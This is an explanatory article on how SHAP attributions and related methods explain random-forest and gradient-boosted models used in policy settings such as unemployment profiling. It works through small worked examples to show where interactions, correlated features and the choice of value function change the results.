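# Using SHAP and LIME to explain tree-ensemble models in policy analysis: what the explanations can and cannot show

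## What is a tree ensemble, and what could it mean to explain one?

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by combining the predictions of many decision trees. The two common forms are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Public agencies use such models mainly to decide where to direct limited help. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement, the early warning system, in which a model scores people, schools or buildings for the risk of a bad outcome and staff intervene where the scores are highest, as far as capacity allows. One mental health outreach programme described in the paper could reach only 200 people at a time.

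Employment offices run similar systems to find jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment, which usually means unemployment lasting more than a year. This is called statistical profiling, and *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) distinguishes it from fixed eligibility rules and from caseworkers' individual judgement. Some of these systems have used tree ensembles; a survey table in *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling* (2021) lists a random forest in Belgium and a combination of random forest and gradient boosting in New Zealand.

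A tree ensemble does not provide a readable account of how it reaches a prediction. Analysts therefore often apply a separate procedure to the trained model to explain its predictions. This is called post-hoc explanation, and SHAP and LIME are the two usual tools for it.

### One tree

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits and gives every case in a group the same prediction. Each split uses one feature, meaning an input variable such as age or household income. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard training procedure. The procedure starts with all the training cases, tries every feature and every possible cut point, and keeps the split that brings the predictions in the two groups closest to the true outcomes. It then repeats the search inside each group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum group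 size. The final groups are called leaves. For a numerical outcome, a leaf's prediction is the average outcome of its training cases. For a yes/no outcome, the share of "yes" cases can serve as a predicted probability.

A small invented model will make this concrete. It predicts a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from two yes/no features, low schooling and rural address:

| | Town address | Rural address |
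|---|---|---|
| Schooling not low | 10% | 20% |
| Low schooling | 30% | 50% |

As a tree, the model splits first on schooling and then splits each half on address, which gives four leaves. The tree is easy to read, but the effect of address still depends on schooling. A rural address adds 10 percentage points to the risk for someone without low schooling and 20 points for someone with it. Statisticians call this an interaction. Many explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number as its share of one prediction, so when features interact, someone has to choose a rule for dividing their joint effect.

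A small change in the training data can alter an early split in a single tree, and with it everything below, because the procedure picks the best split at each step without looking ahead. Wright and colleagues note that trees fitted to different random samples of the same data can differ greatly and that their predictions are often rather poor. Both kinds of ensemble are remedies for these weaknesses.

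### Many trees

A random forest combines decision trees that are deliberately made to differ. Each tree is trained on cases drawn at random with replacement from the original training set, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Each split in a tree must also use a feature from a small random subset of the features. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced this combination. For a numerical outcome, the forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions.

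The restriction on features looks like a handicap, and the reason for it is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that each of B trees has variance σ² (a measure of how much its predictions shift from one training sample to another) and that the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With 500 trees, the average still has about half the variance of a single tree if the correlation is 0.5, and about a fifth if it is 0.2. If one strong feature sits at the top of every tree, the trees resemble each other and averaging reduces the variance only a little, so a random forest keeps that feature out of the top split in some trees. The gain in accuracy can be large. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, Breiman's forest misclassified 24.4% of cases, while its individual trees misclassified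 33.3% on average.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of those before it. In the four-cell example, if a quarter of jobseekers fall in each cell and each tree can split only once, the best first split is on schooling. It predicts 15% for people without low schooling (the average of 10% and 20%) and 40% for people with low schooling. The remaining errors are −5 points in town and +5 in the countryside for the first group, and −10 and +10 for the second. The second tree therefore splits on address, subtracting 7.5 points in town and adding 7.5 in the countryside. Together, the two trees predict 7.5%, 22.5%, 32.5% and 47.5%, each within 2.5 points of the true rate. More one-split trees cannot remove the remaining errors, which come from the interaction between schooling and address. Only a tree that splits on both features can capture it, so boosting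 software normally uses deeper trees. It also adds only a fraction of each tree's correction, which requires more trees but helps prevent fitting noise.

Each tree in an ensemble is readable, but the combined model is not, partly because of its size. In a forest of 500 trees, each six splits deep, a single prediction rests on up to 3,000 conditions. Reading them all would still not explain the prediction. The same feature appears in different trees at different cut points and below different earlier splits, so its contribution in one tree depends on conditions that are absent from the next. The prediction is the sum or average across all the trees, so no single rule accounts for it. Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics*, written for policy readers, makes the same point about forests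 that may contain thousands of trees.

The four-cell model avoids the difficulty only because it is tiny. Two yes/no features allow four possible inputs, so an ensemble of any size that uses only those features is equivalent to a table of four numbers. With twenty yes/no features, the table would need more than a million. The small model is a useful test case because its whole behaviour is known and a reader can check any explanation of it by hand.

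*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) provides a real example. It used boosted trees, trained on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers, to predict how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed. The model accounted for 15% of the variation in duration, which the paper describes as normal for social prediction. Screening the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 56% of those who became long-term unemployed. The ensemble was therefore useful for targeting, but a single tree four levels deep, small enough to read on one sheet of paper, did only slightly worse. Using that tree instead lowered the share of high-risk jobseekers found by 1% to 8%, depending on how many people the office could screen. Explaining either model could not account for most of the variation in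 how long people stayed unemployed, because the models did not predict it.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular jobseeker received a score of 50%. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases, such as which features matter most to its scores in general. A caseworker usually wants a local explanation of a client's score, while a ministry reviewing the system usually wants a global one. Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a standard guide, classes both LIME and Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) as methods for explaining individual predictions, although analysts often average SHAP results over many cases to get a global ranking of features.

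Two older global methods serve as comparisons. Permutation importance, described in *Permutation feature importance* in the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A large fall means the model relies heavily on that feature for its accuracy. Partial dependence sets one feature to the same value for every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each value of the feature gives a curve of the average prediction against that feature.

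In the four-cell model with equal cells, the partial dependence for address is 20% when every jobseeker's address is set to town and 35% when it is set to the countryside, a difference of 15 points. That average is correct, but the difference is 10 points for half the jobseekers and 20 points for the other half.

Permutation importance can rank a feature highly even when it adds little to what another feature already provides. Breiman noticed this when he introduced the method. In a set of diabetes records, one feature ranked far above the rest. A forest using only that feature had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding the second-ranked feature lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the third-ranked feature instead lowered it to 26.4%. The top two features were correlated, meaning that knowing one helps in guessing the other, so they carried some of the same information. The full forest used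 both, so shuffling either one increased its error, even though the second added almost nothing once the first was included. Features in policy data often overlap in this way. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a model whose features count a person's jail bookings over the last six months, the last twelve months and the last five years.

### Three questions behind "why"

An analyst who asks which features "drive" long-term unemployment may mean any of three questions. The first is how the model's prediction depends on the features it receives. The second is how unemployment in the data differs between people who differ in some feature. The third, a policy question, is what would happen to unemployment if a programme changed that feature.

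Researchers have complained for some time that explaining a model gets confused with explaining the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) separates auditing a model, where the analyst checks its behaviour against known facts or legal standards, from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may reasonably want to know how the model treats a combination of features that never occurs, but this would distract someone studying unemployment. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) argues that in many settings analysts want to understand the process that generated the data, but use methods built to describe the model. Freiesleben and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, a predictive model can teach us only about associations in the world. In their running example, a model of Portuguese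 pupils can show how expected mathematics grades vary with language grades, but not that language lessons would raise mathematics grades.

The policy question asks for a causal effect: how the outcome would change if someone set a feature to a different value. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write this with the "do" notation that is standard in causal inference. For a yes/no feature X and an outcome Y, the average causal effect is

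E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

the average outcome if everybody's X were set to 1, minus the average if everybody's were set to 0. What the data supply directly is E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], the difference between the people who happen to have X = 1 and the people who happen to have X = 0. The two can differ whenever these groups are unlike in some other respect that affects the outcome.

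In the unemployment example, the answers can be far apart. Suppose that people in poor health tend to move to the countryside, where rents are lower, and that poor health also makes work harder to find. Poor health is then a confounder, a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome and so makes them correlated. Suppose it affects 60% of rural jobseekers and 20% of those in town, whatever their schooling. For people without low schooling, suppose the true risk of long-term unemployment is 5% in good health and 30% in poor health; for people with low schooling, 20% and 70%. Address itself has no effect on the risk. The four cells still have exactly the same values as before. Without low schooling, the risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% in town and 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% in the countryside. With low schooling, the same calculations give 30% and 50%.

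If 80 of every 100 rural jobseekers have low schooling, compared with 20 of every 100 in town, the two features are correlated and the cells are no longer equal. The average risk is then 44% among rural jobseekers and 14% among those in town.

| Question | Comparison | Difference made by a rural address |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same schooling, address switched in the model's input | 10 or 20 points |
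| Data | Rural jobseekers against town jobseekers, as they are | 30 points |
| Policy | The same people, before and after a move | 0 points |

All three figures are correct. If the analyst compared only people with equal schooling, the answer from the data would again be 10 or 20 points, because this model matches the data perfectly. Real models do not, especially where there are few cases. Freiesleben and colleagues found that their estimates were far less certain for pupils with very low or very high language grades than for those in the middle of the range. In this example, greater accuracy would not change the last row of the table, because the four predicted risks are already exactly right. An employment office could sensibly use them to choose whom to invite for an interview, but it would waste money if it used them to justify a relocation grant.

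The opposite error is also possible, because a feature can contribute little to a model's predictions even though changing it would change the outcome a good deal. This happened in one of five small simulated systems that Flaxman and colleagues built, where a feature affected the outcome only through a second feature that the model also received. Similarly, if a training course helped people into work only by giving them a certificate, data on who took the course would add almost nothing to the predictions of a model that already included the certificate.

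## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains a prediction by dividing the difference between it and the average prediction among the features. In the four-cell model, a jobseeker with low schooling and a rural address has a predicted risk of 50%. Suppose again that the cells are equal in size, so that half of all jobseekers have low schooling, half have a rural address, and neither feature helps predict the other. The average prediction, called the baseline prediction, is then 27.5%. SHAP splits the 22.5 percentage points between 27.5% and 50% into two attributions, called SHAP values, one for schooling and one for address.

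The calculation requires a prediction for every combination of known features, including none. If the analyst knows nothing about a jobseeker, the prediction is the baseline of 27.5%. Knowing only that schooling is low gives 40%, the average of the two low-schooling cells. Knowing only that the address is rural gives 35%, and knowing both facts gives 50%. The rule that supplies these predictions is called the value function. The one used here averages over the unknown features, but other value functions can give different results when features are correlated.

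The amount that a feature adds depends on what the analyst already knows:

| Order in which the analyst learns the features | Schooling adds | Address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling, then address | 12.5 (27.5 to 40) | 10 (40 to 50) |
| Address, then schooling | 15 (35 to 50) | 7.5 (27.5 to 35) |
| Average of the two orders | 13.75 | 8.75 |

The last row contains the SHAP values, which sum to 22.5. Averaging is one way to handle the dependence on order. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* mentions two others: choose an order that puts the most important features first, or report the interactions separately. An analyst who picks one order has to defend that choice, and reporting interactions separately makes the explanation longer. Averaging avoids both problems, but the averaged values don't show that the order mattered.

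### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced this kind of averaging in 1951 and published the best-known account of it in 1953. He developed it for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and have to divide it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), treating feature values as the players. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extended their approach. Lundberg and Lee then proposed SHAP under its present name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, share the same form, a baseline plus one number per feature.

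For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the value function: the prediction when the analyst knows only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the amount that feature i adds to that knowledge. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

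The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all d! feature orders in which the features in S come first and feature i comes next. With three features there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3. It comes second, after a given feature, in one order, so each one-feature set has a weight of 1/6. It comes last in two, so the set of both other features has a weight of 1/3. With two features every weight is 1/2, which is why a plain average was enough in the table above.

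Many other formulas would also divide the 22.5 points. The argument for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Shapley originally stated three, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Modern accounts, such as Laberge and Pequignot's *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), treat the dummy condition as a separate axiom.

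| Axiom | Condition | What it promises a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The SHAP values sum to v(all features) − v(no features) | The explanation accounts for the whole gap between prediction and baseline |
| Symmetry | If i and j always add the same amount to any set containing neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Features with the same role get the same number |
| Dummy | If i adds nothing to any set, then φᵢ = 0 | A feature that never changes the value function gets no credit |
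| Additivity | The SHAP values of a sum of two value functions are the sums of their SHAP values | Explaining each tree and adding up the results explains the ensemble |

Laberge and Pequignot compare the axioms to rules for setting salaries. Employees with equal productivity should earn the same, and employees who do no work should earn nothing. Additivity is harder to motivate with salaries. Their example is someone who works for two companies and whose total pay should be the sum of two independent salaries. For tree ensembles, the value of additivity is mainly practical, since it lets software work on one tree at a time.

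Efficiency guarantees that SHAP values fully account for the model's prediction, but not that they explain the actual outcome. SHAP values would add up exactly to every prediction of the German unemployment model, including the inaccurate ones.

In the four-cell model, one can derive the SHAP values from the axioms without using the formula. The 22.5 points consist of 12.5 that schooling adds on its own, 7.5 that address adds on its own, and 2.5 that appear only when the analyst knows both (50 − 40 − 35 + 27.5). By additivity, one can divide each part separately and add the results. Address contributes nothing to the 12.5 points, so by the dummy axiom they all go to schooling, and for the same reason the 7.5 points all go to address. The two features have the same role in the remaining 2.5 points, so symmetry gives 1.25 to each. The totals are 13.75 for schooling and 8.75 for address. The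 same argument works for any number of features, so the axioms allow only one answer for a given value function. They do not determine which value function to use.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of conditions, in which the important new one is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, regardless of what else the analyst knows, the feature's attribution must not fall. Some common measures violate this condition. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two small trees that score disease risk from fever and cough. The first tree scores 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in it.

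An older method, due to Ando Saabas, follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the tree where cough matters less and only 25 in the tree where it matters more. This is because the second tree splits on cough first, and the method gives less credit to early splits. Cough's SHAP value correctly rises from 30 to 35. Two popular global measures, the number of splits that use a feature and the total improvement in fit from those splits ("gain"), also give cough less credit in the second tree. An analyst using an importance chart from tree software should therefore check which measure it displays.

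Some evidence suggests that people find Shapley's division natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed the simpler tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP, although some participants gave more to the symptom at the top of the tree. This support is modest because the participants could see the whole model, while analysts use SHAP on models that nobody can read.

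### What happens to interactions

The four-cell model has only four kinds of jobseeker, so it is possible to list every SHAP value it can produce:

| Jobseeker | Prediction | SHAP value of schooling | SHAP value of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low schooling, rural | 50% | +13.75 | +8.75 |
| Low schooling, town | 30% | +11.25 | −8.75 |
| Schooling not low, rural | 20% | −13.75 | +6.25 |
| Schooling not low, town | 10% | −11.25 | −6.25 |

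SHAP assigns a rural address 8.75 points for one jobseeker and 6.25 for another because the address interacts with schooling in the model. Someone who sees only the first jobseeker's values, 13.75 and 8.75, cannot tell whether the model adds two separate effects or combines them in some other way.

The loss can be more serious when the joint effect has the opposite sign. In one of their user studies, Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score of 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 relative to a patient with neither. This is the average of the 5 points a symptom adds on its own and the −3 points it adds when the other is already present. The value of 1 satisfies every axiom, even though adding a symptom never changes a patient's score by 1.

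A remedy exists for pairs of features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee define SHAP interaction values, which use the quantity

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The interaction between features i and j for a set S is the amount that adding both to S contributes beyond the sum of what each adds on its own. SHAP takes a weighted sum of these amounts over all sets S that contain neither feature, with weights |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (2(d − 1)!). The 2 in the denominator gives half of the interaction to each feature. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its halves of the interactions. For the rural jobseeker with low schooling, the only possible S is the empty set. The interaction is 2.5 points, so each feature's half is 1.25, and the main effects are 12.5 and 7.5.

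Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained boosted trees on American health survey records of 14,407 people to predict deaths over the following decades. In the ordinary SHAP values, being male always raised the predicted risk. The interaction values between sex and age also showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women varied with age and was largest at about 60. Interaction values produce a lot of output, since a model with 20 features has 190 pairs. They also fold any interaction among three or more features into the figures for pairs and main effects.

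### Calculating SHAP values without trying every set

The Shapley formula requires evaluating the value function for every possible set of known features. Two features have four such sets, and each additional feature doubles the number. Twenty features have more than a million. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues studied a kidney disease model with 333 features, for which the number of sets has 101 digits. For each set, the analyst must average the model's predictions over the unknown features. Exact calculation from the formula is therefore impossible for most real models.

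One solution is to sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a sampling approximation for this reason. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a more economical method that works for any type of model. It turns the problem into a linear regression:

1. Draw a number of sets of features.
2. For each set, keep the person's own values for the features in it, fill in the others from background data (a sample of other cases), and average the model's predictions.
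3. Regress these averages on yes/no indicators for whether each feature was in the set. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

The regression gives a set S the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a set of two has 1/8. Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they come closest to isolating a single feature. The formula gives the empty set and the full set infinite weight, so the fitted equation must exactly match the baseline for the empty set and the actual prediction for the full set.

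The four-cell regression can be solved by hand. Knowing only schooling raises the prediction by 12.5 points, and knowing only address raises it by 7.5. These add up to 20, but the two coefficients must sum to 22.5. Because the two sets have equal weights, the best fit splits the remaining 2.5 points equally, giving coefficients of 13.75 for schooling and 8.75 for address, the same as before.

KernelSHAP is exact for the chosen value function if the regression includes every set. With a sample of sets, it gives estimates that can vary slightly between runs. Lundberg and Lee tested it on decision trees with 10 and 100 available features and found that it needed fewer model evaluations than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. Explaining a whole dataset this way is still slow. For the kidney disease data, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost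 two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

### How TreeSHAP uses the tree

TreeSHAP avoids sampling sets of features because a tree uses its features in a very restricted way. Software offers two versions, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. The version that software labels "interventional" is easier to follow by hand. The label refers to replacing values in the model's input, not to changing anything in the world. This version compares the person with one reference case from the background data at a time, and Laberge and Pequignot prove that it gives exact Shapley values. The procedure goes as follows:

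1. Explain each tree separately and then add or average the results. Additivity permits this.
2. Within a tree, treat each leaf separately, again by additivity. A leaf contributes its prediction if a case reaches it and zero otherwise.
3. Follow the path to the leaf and compare the person with the reference case at each split. If both would take the branch towards the leaf, the split makes no difference. If neither would, no mixture of their values can reach the leaf, so it contributes nothing. If only one would, the leaf requires that one's value for the feature.
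4. Count the features that must come from the person (a) and those that must come from the reference case (b). If the path requires the same feature from both, the leaf is again out of reach.
5. Give each of the a features a credit of (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! times the leaf's prediction, and each of the b features a debit of a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times it.

The last step avoids the sum over all sets of features. Among the features that matter for a leaf, only one combination of values reaches it, with the a features taking the person's values and the b features taking the reference case's values. Switching one of the a features to the person's value makes a difference only when it completes that combination, and switching one of the b features does so only when it breaks the combination. Each of these features therefore has a single non-zero term in the Shapley formula, with a weight that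 depends only on a and b.

For the rural jobseeker with low schooling, compared with a town jobseeker whose schooling is not low, the four leaves contribute:

| Leaf | Prediction | To schooling | To address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling not low, town | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Schooling not low, rural | 20 | −10 | +10 |
| Low schooling, town | 30 | +15 | −15 |
| Low schooling, rural | 50 | +25 | +25 |
| Sum | | 25 | 15 |

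The two features' points add up to 40, the gap between the two jobseekers' predictions. Against a rural reference case without low schooling, schooling gets 30 points and address gets none. Against a town reference case with low schooling, address gets 20 and schooling gets none. Both get zero against a reference case identical to the jobseeker. Averaged over the four comparisons, schooling gets (25 + 30 + 0 + 0)/4 = 13.75 points and address gets (15 + 0 + 20 + 0)/4 = 8.75.

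Each comparison requires at most one pass through each tree. Laberge and Pequignot show that the amount of computation in the current software grows in proportion to the number of splits and leaves, regardless of the number of features. Each additional reference case adds computation, so a large background sample takes longer.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the original algorithm of Lundberg, Erion and Lee, needs no reference cases. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Doing this separately for every set of known features would take time of order T × L × 2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves each and M features. The algorithm instead processes all the sets together as it moves down each tree. It records the proportion of sets of each size that reaches each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on set size.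 This reduces the time to order T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree.

For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features (M = 100), D² is 100, while 2^M is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that their program explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds. Computing interaction values multiplies the time by the number of features, which is still feasible for many models. TreeSHAP is described as "exact" because its results have no sampling error, so a second run with the same model, settings and background data gives the same numbers. This exactness does not make the value function any more appropriate.

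### Why a negative value can go with a positive effect

The sign of a SHAP value is easiest to understand in a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where each w is a coefficient. If the value function fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, learning feature j always changes the prediction by the same amount, whatever else the analyst knows. No averaging over orders is necessary, and Lundberg and Lee give the result as

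φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ).

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the person's value minus the average value. The baseline is the prediction for someone who is average on every feature. It equals the intercept, b, only if the products of each coefficient and its feature's average sum to zero, as when all the averages are zero.

Suppose that each year out of work adds 4 points to a jobseeker's predicted risk and that the average jobseeker has been out of work for two years. For someone who has been out of work for six months, this feature then has a SHAP value of 4 × (0.5 − 2) = −6. The value is negative because six months is less than the average, not because time out of work lowers this person's risk. In this model, more time out of work raises the predicted risk for everyone.

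The value also depends on the comparison group. If the office used the same model but compared the same person with jobseekers who had been out of work for three months on average, the SHAP value would be +1. Someone who had been out of work for exactly two years, the original group's average, would have a SHAP value of zero in that group, however large the coefficient. Tree ensembles have no single coefficient, but their SHAP values depend on the comparison group in the same way. A caseworker who reads "−6" therefore needs to know which group the model's average describes.

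### Reading the plots

Analysts rarely report SHAP values one person at a time. They usually show a bar chart that ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value over many cases. Signed values can cancel out when averaged, and in the four-cell model they average to zero for both features. The mean absolute values are 12.5 for schooling and 7.5 for address, so the chart would rank schooling first. It would not show that low schooling raises the predicted risk, because the bars have no sign. It would also not show the interaction, which makes some attributions larger and others smaller by the same amount, leaving both averages unchanged.

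The length of a bar also depends on both the size of an effect and the number of people it concerns. For example, a criminal record might add 20 points to the predicted risk in a linear model, and one jobseeker in twenty might have one. By the linear formula, people with a record then have a SHAP value of 19 and everyone else has −1, so the mean absolute value is 1.9. A second feature that adds only 3.8 points, but that half of jobseekers have, also has a mean absolute value of 1.9. The two bars are equally long, although the difference between a large effect on a few people and a small effect on many could matter a good deal to an office deciding where to offer intensive help.

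The beeswarm plot, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee call a summary plot, shows each person's SHAP values. Each feature has a row, and each row has one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person's feature value is high or low. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. The criminal record would appear as a dense cluster just left of zero and a few dots far to the right. In the American mortality data, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found similar long tails to the right for many medical measurements, so features with low overall rankings could be very important for a few individuals.

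The colours in a beeswarm plot show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the prediction, but the plot does not connect one person's dots across the rows. A reader can see that some rural jobseekers have a SHAP value of 8.75 for address and others 6.25, but not that the higher value belongs to those with low schooling.

A dependence plot is better suited to this. It shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot per person. If a feature had no interactions, people with the same value of it would normally have the same SHAP value, so vertical spread is a sign of interaction. In the four-cell model, the plot for address would have dots at two heights, 2.5 points apart, for both rural and town jobseekers. A partial dependence curve would have only one height for each group.

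The analyst still has to find the source of the spread, usually by colouring the dots by a second feature. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee coloured a plot of blood pressure by age, they found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones. They suggest that high blood pressure may take time to cause fatal complications. This is a reasonable medical hypothesis, but the plot does not test it, because it shows only how the model combines the two features. If the spread comes from several features at once, colouring by any one of them may not reveal the source.

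For yes/no outcomes, analysts often compute SHAP values in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so the values in all these plots may sum to the prediction in log odds rather than percentage points. An attribution of 0.5 would move a risk of 10% to about 15%, but a risk of 50% to about 62%.

The standard plots also contain no information about accuracy. A feature that the model uses to fit noise can have a long bar, because the bar measures how far the feature moves predictions, not whether it moves them closer to the truth. Permutation importance measures the effect on accuracy, and SHAP can do something similar if the analyst divides the model's error among the features instead of its prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using records of 147,000 procedures.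 They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error that SHAP attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began.

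## Why can SHAP give different answers for the same model?

SHAP can assign different values to the same prediction because SHAP software offers more than one value function, which is the rule for making a prediction when only some features are known. The choice of value function made no difference in the four-cell model used so far because schooling and address were unrelated, but it matters when they are correlated.

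Suppose instead that 40% of jobseekers have both low schooling and a rural address, 40% have neither, 10% have only low schooling, and 10% have only a rural address. The four predictions are still 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, but the baseline prediction rises from 27.5% to 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 29%. For a jobseeker with both features, the 50% prediction is 21 points above the baseline, and SHAP divides those points between the two features.

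### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

Suppose the analyst knows that this jobseeker has low schooling but does not know the address. The marginal value function draws the address from the whole population, half of which is rural, and gives (30 + 50)/2 = 40%. The conditional value function draws it only from jobseekers with low schooling, 80% of whom are rural, and gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 46%.

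If f is the model, S the set of known features and x_S their values for this person, the two definitions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where X_rest stands for the unknown features. Under the marginal rule, the unknown features keep their usual relation to one another but lose any relation to the known ones. The conditional rule preserves both. In general the two agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out in a survey of attribution methods.

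Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses a third rule, filling in unknown features from the counts of training cases at each branch. Its results therefore depend on the layout of the tree.

In a tree that splits on schooling first and address second, the algorithm follows the low-schooling branch if the analyst knows only the schooling. On that branch, 80% of the training cases went on to the rural leaf, so the result is 46%, the same as under the conditional rule. If the analyst knows only the address, the algorithm starts at the schooling split, where half of all training cases went each way. It therefore weights the two rural leaves equally and gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35%, the same as under the marginal rule. The known address cannot affect these weights because they come from counts of all jobseekers, rural or not. In a tree that splits on address first, the result matches the conditional rule when only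 the address is known and the marginal rule when only the schooling is known.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, schooling split first | Path-dependent, address split first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction knowing nothing | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Knowing low schooling | 40 | 46 | 46 | 40 |
| Knowing rural address | 35 | 44 | 35 | 44 |
| Knowing both | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP value of schooling | 13 | 11.5 | 16 | 8.5 |
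| SHAP value of address | 8 | 9.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Under the marginal rule, for example, schooling adds 11 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 13. All four pairs sum to 21 and satisfy the Shapley axioms for their own value function.

The marginal and conditional results differ by 1.5 points here, which would rarely change a decision. The two path-dependent results are much further apart, although the trees have the same four leaves and make the same prediction for everybody. Schooling appears to matter three times as much as address in one tree and less than address in the other. In a forest where half the trees split each way, the values would average 12.25 and 8.75, which match neither the marginal nor the conditional results.

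### An error that more data do not remove

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the problem to one step in path-dependent TreeSHAP. The chance that a person whose features are only partly known reaches a given leaf is the product of the chances at each split on the way. Each of these should depend on the earlier splits and on everything the analyst knows about the person. When a split uses an unknown feature, the algorithm instead takes the share of training cases that went each way, which reflects only the earlier splits. This is correct if the unknown feature is unrelated to the known ones. If they are related, the result can be wrong, because the algorithm takes account of a known feature only below the point where the tree splits on it.

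A larger training set makes these shares more precise, but they remain shares of the wrong group. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values need not converge to the marginal SHAP values, however much data the analyst has. Their proof uses two trees with identical predictions. In both, the case being explained has a prediction of 10, the baseline is 7, and the marginal SHAP value of the first feature is 1.5. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives that feature 4.25 in the tree that splits on it first and −1.25 in the other. An analyst would report that the feature raised the prediction for the first tree and lowered it for the second.

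In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) construct two trees that compute the same function. The first splits of the two trees separate the outcomes almost equally well, so in practice a slightly different sample could lead the training procedure to choose either one. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees in at least 27% of cases, while the marginal values are the same for both. Filom and colleagues also show that the path-dependent rule estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional value function, even with very large datasets.

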